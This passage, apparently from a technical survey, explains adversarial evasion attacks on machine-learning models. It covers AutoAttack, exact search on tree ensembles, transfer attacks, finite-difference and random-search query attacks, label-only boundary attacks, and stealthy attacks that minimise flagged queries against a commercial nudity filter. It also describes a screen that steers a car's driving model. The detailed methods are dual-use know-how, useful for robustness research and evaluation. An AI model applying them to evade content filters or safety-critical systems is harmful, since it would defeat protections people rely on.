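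These attacks take few gradient steps. The iterative attack moved each pixel by at most 1/256 per step, so a change of 3.6/255 takes at least four steps. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps. Researchers usually run more to be safe. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), for example, tested a detector of adversarial images against PGD with 40 and 100 steps. Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change needs much more computation. When comparing their seven functions, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of $c$, although 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

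### AutoAttack

Defended models are harder to test because a badly configured attack can fail and make a weak defence look strong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes of failure in PGD.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose the model's scores for three classes are 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. The model assigns it a probability of about 0.95, and the gradient is roughly proportional to the remaining 0.05. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but it shrinks that remaining probability to about $e^{-300}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking,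 in which the gradients become useless although adversarial examples still exist.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example it is −0.5 before and after the multiplication. They also made the step size automatic. Their version of PGD, called APGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$. It checks its progress at intervals, and if too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

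AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the new loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

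The total is up to 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus the queries. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Because the settings are the same for every model, the result does not depend on how well the defence's developers tune the attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a test that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

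The median drop was about 4 points, and many networks with adversarial training lost only two or three, so these results do not show that most defences were worthless. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier under attack fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, almost entirely because of Square Attack. None of the gradient-based attacks in the ensemble brought it below 90.57%, which fits the conjecture that attacks using only gradients would not improve much on PGD. Croce and Hein could test only defences whose models or code they could get, so their sample may leave out weaker ones.

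### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but if an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with a given attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

This applies to AutoAttack too. One of the 49 models jumps abruptly between outputs, so its gradients are misleading. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack with twice the queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images, and accuracy fell to 8.0%.

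Habibi and colleagues' own defence is a recent example. Their model has random internal states, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over repeated runs, and measured a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10. A transfer attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered this to 70.59%. An attacker with full access can run that attack too, so the true figure is at most 70.59%, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower it further. Robust accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, which they take as a sign that the model's gradients are informative, but the success of the transfer attack suggests they are not.

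A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no allowed change to an input causes a misclassification. Croce and Hein could compare the lower and upper bounds for one digit classifier. Its developers had verified a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. Most large networks have no such proof, so only the upper bound from the attack is available.

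### Exact search on decision trees

Some models, such as ensembles of decision trees, have no useful gradients. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows the branches to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from many trees and classifies by the sign of the total. Small changes to the input usually don't change the result of any comparison, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

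An attacker with full knowledge of the trees can search exactly for the smallest change that evades the model. For example, a single tree might first test whether $x_1 < 2$. If it is, the tree tests whether $x_1 < 1$ and returns −2 if true and 1 if false. If $x_1 \geq 2$, the tree tests whether $x_2 < 1$ and returns −1 if true and 2 if false. The input (0, 3) reaches the −2 leaf. Reaching a positive leaf requires raising $x_1$ to 1 or to 2, so the smallest evasion is a change of 1.

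An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has $16^{1000}$ combinations of leaves, most of them contradictory. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each comparison becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. The constraints keep the comparisons consistent (if $x_1 < 1$ then $x_1 < 2$), select one leaf per tree and require the sum of the leaf values to change sign. A standard solver then finds the input closest to the original that satisfies these constraints.

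If the solver finishes, its answer is exact. It either finds an adversarial example or, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out, proves that none exists for that input.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The tree ensembles had error rates of at most 0.25%, but evading them took the smallest changes of all the models tested, in every norm. The comparison with the neural network is uneven because the trees' figures are exact, while the network's came from gradient descent, which may have missed smaller changes. But the trees were also easier to evade than the linear models, for which the solver gave exact answers.

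Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input that gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The exact solver worked on ordinary ensembles. On an ensemble trained on adversarial examples, it was still running after a day, and the best solution it found in an hour was again only an upper bound on the smallest change. A faster method for such cases repeatedly changes whichever single feature helps most until the classification flips, but it does not guarantee the smallest change.

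## Attacks built on a similar model

In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads or trains a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and sends the resulting adversarial input to the target. The attacker doesn't need to query the target to create this input, but an attacker with query access can also train the surrogate on the target's outputs.

Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change is poorly suited to attacks through a surrogate. It leaves the input barely past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is probably in a slightly different place. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

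### How much of the attack carries over

Demontis and colleagues treated the loss as linear near the original input. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best change for the surrogate is then a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla_x \hat{\ell}$. The same step raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \, R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

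where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the target's gradient. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A white-box attacker has $R = 1$, so $R$ is the share of the white-box gain that the transfer attacker keeps. In the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of equal size, a surrogate with 75% of the signs right has $R = 0.5$, and it did shift the score by half as much as the true weights.

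The formula also includes the size of the target's gradient, so a target with a large gradient is vulnerable to any reasonably well-aligned surrogate. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training, tends to make the gradient smaller.

The linear approximation leaves out a third factor, which is how bumpy the surrogate's loss is. In a complex model, the local peaks of the loss depend on the particular training examples, so an attack may climb a peak that the target doesn't have. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss and usually produces adversarial examples that transfer better, so copying the target's architecture may not be the best choice.

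To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on handwritten 8s and 9s, each in a simple and a complex version with similar accuracy. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. For every kind they could attack with gradients, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to evade. Attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were closer to the target's. The cosine between the two gradients can rank surrogates of any type, but gradient size is comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm, so a linear model with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to attack.

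### Why separately trained models have similar gradients

The cosine measures how well an attack should transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models would have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this similarity to linearity. If networks behave almost linearly and learn similar functions for the same task, the direction of a change to the input matters more than the exact starting point. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that this explanation went against the earlier belief that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions of the input space.

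In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many directions of misclassification two models share by searching for perpendicular changes to an input that all cause errors. For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the examples that transferred formed a 25-dimensional space. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely the regions of two models are to overlap. They also found that the models' boundaries lie at similar distances from ordinary inputs along these directions, so a change large enough to fool the surrogate will often be roughly large enough to fool the target.

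Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples stem from the data. As *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarizes their theory, models learn some features that people can see and others that are too faint for people to notice but still correlate with the labels. Adversarial examples exploit the faint features, so two models that rely on the same ones will fail on the same altered images.

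These accounts are mostly compatible. Shared faint patterns would give two models similar gradients, and the directions that alter those patterns would form a shared space. The feature account also implies that a model that ignores the faint patterns should lose some accuracy, since they help to predict the label, and that better optimisation alone would not remove the problem.

The evidence for all of these accounts covers fewer cases than the accounts are meant to explain. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer and object that the traditional ones rest on simple attacks with very large budgets against undefended models.

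### Making examples that transfer

The attacks that work best on the surrogate can transfer badly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared published transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The iterative gradient sign attack fooled its surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the pictures, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit details of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share.

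Momentum was an early remedy. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over at each step. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out.

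Later methods extend the averaging in other ways. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) adds gradients from random points near the current image. Input variation computes the gradient on an altered copy of the image, such as one randomly resized and padded (DIM). Feature attacks disturb a middle layer of the network, because different architectures have more in common there than in their final scores. BFA, one such attack, is designed to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to use. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once.

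The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks. ViT and Swin are transformers, whose architecture differs greatly from ResNet-50's.

| Attack on the surrogate | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and resizing (DIM) | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
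| Momentum and nearby gradients (VMI-FGSM) | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| Momentum with four surrogates | used as surrogate | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Intermediate features (BFA) | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Many random transformations (OPS) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The cosine formula shows why using several surrogates helps. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and all these parts are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates keeps the common part and shrinks the individual parts, which raises the cosine to 0.63. Even an unlimited number of surrogates would only reach 0.71, because the target's gradient also has a part of its own. Real surrogates also resemble each other in ways that the target may not share, so adding near-copies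 helps less than in this example.

These success rates can overstate an attack's effect because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the target would have made on the original image. That probably explains why even the weakest attacks scored about 40% against an adversarially trained model. Many newer methods need far more computation per step because they compute gradients on many altered copies of the image. Some gradient methods published after VMI-FGSM performed worse than it did, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the newer methods' developers had compared them with weak alternatives.

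Making the target predict a particular wrong class is much harder. The logit attack, which maximises the surrogate's score for the chosen class over 300 steps, succeeded on 22.8% of pictures against VGG-16 and 2.4% against ViT. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, reached 80.5% and 41.5% against the same two models. Against the adversarially trained model, OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time, and every other targeted attack in the comparison succeeded at most 0.3% of the time.

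### What partial knowledge costs

Biggio and colleagues compared attackers with perfect and limited knowledge in 2013. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) makes the same comparison for Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters, and updates it with the training data. It then predicts a distribution of outcomes, which includes the model's uncertainty. An attacker can try to shift the mean of that distribution or change the whole distribution.

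The first test used an artificial regression problem with two input variables. The attacker knew neither the prior nor the training data, so it built a surrogate model using a different prior and fresh data from the same source. Attacks on the mean did about as well as with full knowledge when changes to the input were small, but significantly worse beyond an $L_2$ change of 0.3. At roughly that size, the fully informed attacker hit the desired value exactly, so any error in the surrogate made the attack miss for larger changes.

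The attacker then tried to quadruple the variance of the prediction without moving the mean, and no attack succeeded at any budget. This is likely because the mean depends on the relationship between the variables, which both datasets share, while the variance at a given input depends on where the training points lie. In a related test with only ten data points, even a fully informed attacker with a budget of 1 could not completely reach the desired distribution.

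In a second test, which gave a different result, the target was a small Bayesian neural network that predicts the quality of white wine from 11 measurements. A winery falsifies the measurements, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, to raise a wine's expected value to 3. With the true measurements the value was about 1.4, so a winery that changed nothing would fall 1.6 short.

| What the attacker lacks | Average miss |
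|---|---|
| Nothing | close to 0 |
| The network's architecture | close to 0 |
| The 4 least predictive measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive measurements | 1.36 |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the architecture, but it lost most of its effect without the most informative features. Arce and colleagues call the attack without those features reasonably effective, which seems generous, since it closed only about 15% of the gap. Attacks on the full distribution also worked in this test, and only the attacker without the most informative features did much worse. The total failure in the artificial problem therefore does not generalise to every Bayesian model. Missing data matter most when the attacker is trying to change a quantity that depends on the exact data.

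### Transfer to defended models

Wang and colleagues' comparison used a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that ImageNet evaluations commonly allow. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 attacks at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. Nine were transfer attacks, two used only queries, and two combined queries with surrogates. The targets included ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate to collect several versions of it, then attacks them in turn. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on one with a defence from 2020, although the detailed results list rates between 2.27% and 2.92% for three networks with that defence. Running the attacks for up to five times as many steps made little difference.

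The same experiments measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker against a defended model. The transfer attacks in this table used undefended surrogates.

| Attacker's access to the target | ResNet-50 with the 2020 defence | Swin-L with newer adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (AutoAttack) | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Confidence scores (Square Attack) | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| Labels (SignFlip) | 4.29% | 1.65% |
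| None (best transfer attack) | 2.92% | 1.14% |

An attacker without the parameters can therefore still succeed on most pictures against an undefended network. But against these two defended networks, the attacker with the parameters succeeded 15 and 23 times as often as the one with only an ordinary surrogate.

Part of that gap comes from choosing the wrong surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues made the examples on adversarially trained surrogates, success against defended targets rose by 6.49 percentage points on average (6.42 in their results section). Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack that varies the connections inside its surrogate, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The success rate of BASES, which uses the target's answers to reweight an ensemble, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The new BASES ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design and type of training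 as Swin-L, so an attacker without such a similar model might gain less.

Across 1,000 pictures, the gradients of defended targets had a higher cosine similarity with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This is what Demontis and colleagues' formula predicts. The feature account also fits if adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint patterns, because an attacker using an ordinary surrogate would then alter patterns that have little effect on the defended target.

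Using defended surrogates against an undefended target reduced attack success by 35.19 points on average. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence, even without knowing its parameters.

A defence that does well against white-box attacks can still do badly against transfer attacks. One of the tested models, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with the plain 2020 defence. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the model vulnerable because it resembles the attackers' surrogates.

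A company testing its own model also has to choose surrogates, and it can't try every model an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using some surrogates that respond to inputs much as the target does and some that respond very differently. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which ranges from 0 to 1, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35 for image networks, but they report no experiments. Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that the test set should also include both defended and undefended surrogates.

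### Vision-language models and driving

Attacks also transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. Many of these models learn by placing matching pictures and captions close together in an internal space, and Wang and colleagues cite this shared structure as one reason attacks transfer between them. One method they describe, VLATTACK, alternates between changing the picture and changing the text, and its examples fool models that the attacker never used.

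In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car that drives ahead of the victim. The screen shows patterns that make the victim's driving model steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and the attacker's software switches patterns to try to keep the victim on a route the attacker has chosen. With patterns made on the victim's own model, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes for each of two driving models.

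Sun and colleagues tested transfer by making patterns on one version of a driving model called TCP and using them against two other versions. On four simulated routes, one of these versions followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The other, which had received further training, covered between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route. The victims' steering changed in the intended direction after 71% to 100% of the pattern switches, compared with about 78% when the attacker had the victim's own model.

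All three versions use a ResNet-34 to process the camera image, so the surrogate closely resembled the target. The feedback loop also makes transfer easier than in image classification, because the attacker can correct a weak response with a stronger pattern a moment later. Sun and colleagues set no $\epsilon$ for what the screen displays, so the attacker can give the screen's pixels any value, whereas an attack with $\epsilon = 4/255$ can change each pixel by less than 2% of its range.

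## Attacks that learn from the model's answers

An attacker who can query the target can measure its gradient directly and needs no surrogate. Suppose the target returns a score for every class, so the attacker can compute the loss for any image they send. They raise pixel value $i$ by a small amount $h$, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x + h e_i) - \ell(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

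where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This is a two-sided finite difference, and it takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 40 steps of PGD would take about 12 million. Query attacks get by with far fewer because a rough idea of the gradient is often enough.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

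ZOO (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) still uses the finite difference, but at each step it measures and changes only a small random batch of pixel values. Early attacks of this kind still needed tens to hundreds of thousands of queries per ImageNet picture, according to *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018).

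Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixels at once, in random directions. The attacker draws $n$ directions $u_i$ from a normal distribution, measures the slope of the loss along each, and averages:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2 \sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(x + \sigma u_i) - \ell(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes. The estimate is right on average and takes $2n$ queries however many pixels the image has, but it is very noisy. If the loss is nearly linear around $x$, the cosine between $\hat{g}$ and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With 50 directions on a 224 by 224 image, that is 0.018, so an $L_2$ step along the estimate raises the loss by less than 2% as much as a white-box step of the same length. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 100,000 queries.

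The attack works because the correct part of each step adds up, while the errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. After 100 steps and 10,000 queries, the total change has a cosine of about 0.18 with the gradient, provided the gradient's direction has not changed much between steps. At a budget of 8/255, this has roughly the same effect as a perfectly aimed change of 1.4/255. Carlini and Wagner fooled ordinary ImageNet networks with changes of about 1/255. A network that withstands perfectly aimed changes several times larger would also withstand this attack.

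The bandit method of Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2019) saves queries by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The attacker can therefore start from the previous estimate and treat a block of pixels as one, though this loses any detail finer than a block. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 9,408, and measuring 50 directions then gives an estimate whose cosine with the block-averaged gradient is 0.07. Co and colleagues cite a success rate of 92.9% on ImageNet for the method, with about 1,000 queries per image.

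Their own attack has far fewer unknowns. They overlay the image with Perlin noise, a pattern that film studios use to generate natural-looking textures, and search over its four parameters: two wavelengths, the number of layers and the spacing of the bands. Successful attacks took fewer than ten queries on average. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the average excludes failed attacks and the method cannot target a chosen class.

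### Random search

Square Attack searches randomly instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by changing every pixel value by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. At each step, it picks a random square of the image, replaces the changes inside it with new ones of the same size, and queries the model once. It keeps the new square if the loss has improved and otherwise restores the old one. Using only full-sized changes makes sense under an $L_\infty$ budget, for the same reason as in FGSM.

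SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient systematically, flipping the signs of a whole region, keeping the flip if it helps, and then trying smaller regions. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query attacks in *BlackboxBench*. Among the score-based attacks that use no surrogate, they found that Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator.

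The perturbation budget has a large effect on these results. Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per image. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images, and every other attack succeeded on 100%.

### Finding the boundary from labels

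Labels give an attacker useful information only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks start from an image the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary towards the original image.

The Boundary Attack (2018) works by trial and error. It takes a small random step and keeps it if the new image is still misclassified and closer to the original. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

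HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces before it moves:

1. It starts with a misclassified image, such as a photograph of something else, and uses binary search on the line to the original $x$ to find a point $x_b$ on the boundary.
2. It adds $n$ small random changes $r_i$ to $x_b$ and queries each result. It sets $z_i = 1$ if the model misclassifies the image and $z_i = -1$ if not, and computes the direction

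$$\delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i r_i$$

3. It takes a large step from $x_b$ along $\delta$, into the misclassified region, and halves the step until the model does misclassify the image. It then returns to the binary search, which now ends closer to $x$.

The direction estimate is surprisingly good, considering that each query returns a single bit. If the boundary is locally flat, 1,000 label queries give a cosine of about 0.065 with the true perpendicular. With 1,000 score queries, the cosine with the gradient is about 0.058 for 500 two-sided measurements, or 0.081 for 1,000 one-sided ones. Label-only attacks need many queries mostly because the attacker starts far from the original input and has to find the boundary again after every move.

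They also have to place $x_b$ very close to the boundary. A random change of length $r$ moves the image only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ toward or away from the boundary, or $r/388$ for a 224 by 224 image. If $x_b$ is further from the boundary than that, nearly all the answers will be the same. Real services make this difficult because they accept ordinary image files, in which each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial nudity detector, they had to search in steps of 1/255 instead of the usual 0.001. They think this is why the detector was much harder to evade than their other targets.

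A related group of attacks searches over directions from the original image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : F(x + r v) \ne y\}$$

where $F$ is the predicted label, so $g(v)$ is the distance to the boundary in direction $v$. OPT measures this distance in many nearby directions, with a binary search for each. Sign-OPT asks only whether each new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the current one, which takes one query. RayS, designed for the $L_\infty$ norm, uses directions made up of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs in one rectangle at a time and measures the distance only if a single query has shown an improvement.

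Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many queries the $L_2$ attacks needed to reduce the median change to 10 on an ordinary ImageNet network. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, is about 6.6/255 per pixel value. A query is flagged if the model assigned it to the class the attacker was trying to avoid.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
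| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |

### Comparing attacks on one network

The BlackboxBench leaderboard lists query counts for many attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The figures below are for attacks that try to make an ordinary ResNet-50 predict a chosen wrong class, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). MCG and CISA also use surrogate models.

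| Attack | Answers used | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 97.8% | 2,436 | 1,365 |
| Bandit method | scores | 100% | 1,098 | 632 |
| SignHunter | scores | 100% | 857 | 445 |
| Square Attack | scores | 100% | 605 | 389 |
| MCG with Square Attack | scores and surrogates | 100% | 158 | 64 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 88% | 3,890 | 3,209 |
| RayS | labels | 100% | 1,982 | 1,254 |
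| CISA | labels and a surrogate | 100% | 1,866 | 1,244 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient by finite differences would take 6,144 queries. Every attack in the table uses fewer queries than that, on average, when it succeeds. An attacker who can't see the model's scores needs about three times as many queries, based on the best attacks without surrogates. The increase can be much larger on ImageNet, as it was in Suya and colleagues' tests.

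The averages cover only successful attacks, so an attack that usually fails can still have a low average query count. In the untargeted $L_2$ test on the same network, the Boundary Attack averaged 2,103 queries and HopSkipJump averaged 2,692, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on only 5% of images, compared with 90% for HopSkipJump.

Attack performance also varies widely between images, which averages don't show. Zheng and colleagues found ImageNet images on which every query attack failed or needed a great many queries, and their plots showed that these images were far from the decision boundary. Newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, generally took more queries and had lower attack success rates than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother, less fragmented boundaries.

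The evidence on defended networks is less consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, adversarial training lowered MCG's success rate by only 10 to 15%. Djilani and colleagues, who argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks against weak defences, measured a success rate of 16% for Square Attack on a defended ResNet-50. The test conditions explain much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes about twice as large and up to 100,000 queries, and one of their two defended networks had been trained only on changes of 1/255.

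On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, adversarial training reduces Square Attack's targeted success rate from 100% to 11%. RayS reaches 31% on the same defended network, although it uses only labels. An attacker with scores can always ignore them, so that gap must come from the design or settings of the attacks. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how much scores help an attacker against a defended model.

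### Adding a surrogate

Hybrid attacks combine queries with a surrogate. The simplest kind, which Suya and colleagues built from Square Attack, queries the target only if a transfer attack fails. Other hybrids use the surrogate to guide their queries. For example, PRGF, a score-based attack, biases its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.2 with the target's. By the cosine formula, an attacker using random directions would need about 12,500 queries to do as well on a 224 by 224 image, but computing the surrogate's gradient takes none. Two queries along that gradient then measure how steeply the target's loss rises in that direction, which limits how much a misleading surrogate can harm the attack.

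MCG trains a generator of adversarial changes on surrogate models, adjusts it to each image, and passes the result to an ordinary query attack. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the mean number of queries Square Attack needed from 605 to 158. BASES adjusts the weights of an ensemble of surrogates, so it has only one unknown per surrogate.

Surrogates also help label-only attacks. CISA starts from an adversarial example made on a surrogate, then uses the target's labels to reduce the change. Zheng and colleagues rank it first among label-only attacks on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its advantage depends on the norm and on which attack it is compared with. In the untargeted $L_2$ test, CISA averaged 256 queries, about a tenth as many as HopSkipJump and half as many as Triangle Attack, which uses geometry and no surrogate. In the $L_\infty$ test it averaged 1,033, more than SignFlip (203) or RayS (512), neither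 of which uses a surrogate. Newer work also adds surrogates to the direction-searching attacks, as in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025).

All these savings are relative to attacks that use only queries. A hybrid should also beat a transfer attack from the same surrogates, or the queries are wasted. *TransferBench* made that comparison for attacks that use ensembles of surrogates, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that refining the attack with queries brought little or no benefit. It also found that existing methods did not generalize to harder settings, including robust targets. These findings are compatible with the results for MCG, which speeds up a full query attack, but they suggest that when an ensemble attack succeeds after a handful of queries, its success is mostly due to the surrogates.

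Queries can also improve the surrogate. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an attacker who has some of the training images, replaces their labels with the target's answers and trains a surrogate on the result. The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images. Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes as many queries as running Square Attack on about 83 images at 605 queries each. An attacker with thousands of images to attack therefore needs fewer queries with the surrogate, provided its adversarial examples transfer to the target.

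### Learning more from each flagged query

On a content filter, where flagged queries hurt the attacker most, Debenedetti and colleagues' stealthy attacks replace binary search with a walk toward the boundary from the unflagged side. This helps some attacks much more than others. HopSkipJump spends 93% of its queries on single checks around the boundary. The filter flags about half of these whatever the attacker does, because the attacker does not yet know the boundary's orientation. Each check yields one bit, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query. A 10,000-step walk locates the boundary to within one ten-thousandth of the line's length, which gives about 13 bits for one flagged query.

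OPT gains the most from being made stealthy because it spends 98% of its queries measuring distances. It needs more than five times as many queries in total as HopSkipJump, but its stealthy version makes fewer flagged queries than either HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. To make HopSkipJump stealthy, Debenedetti and colleagues had to replace its direction estimate with OPT's.

They also adapted known convergence results to compare the two ways of estimating a direction. Over $T$ steps, OPT needs on the order of $T^2/d$ flagged queries and Sign-OPT needs on the order of $T^2 d$, which is $d^2$ times more. For a 224 by 224 image, $d^2$ is about 23 billion, but the two query counts are upper bounds that assume a smooth distance function and ignore constants. In the experiments, the stealthy attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

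### How visible the attacks are

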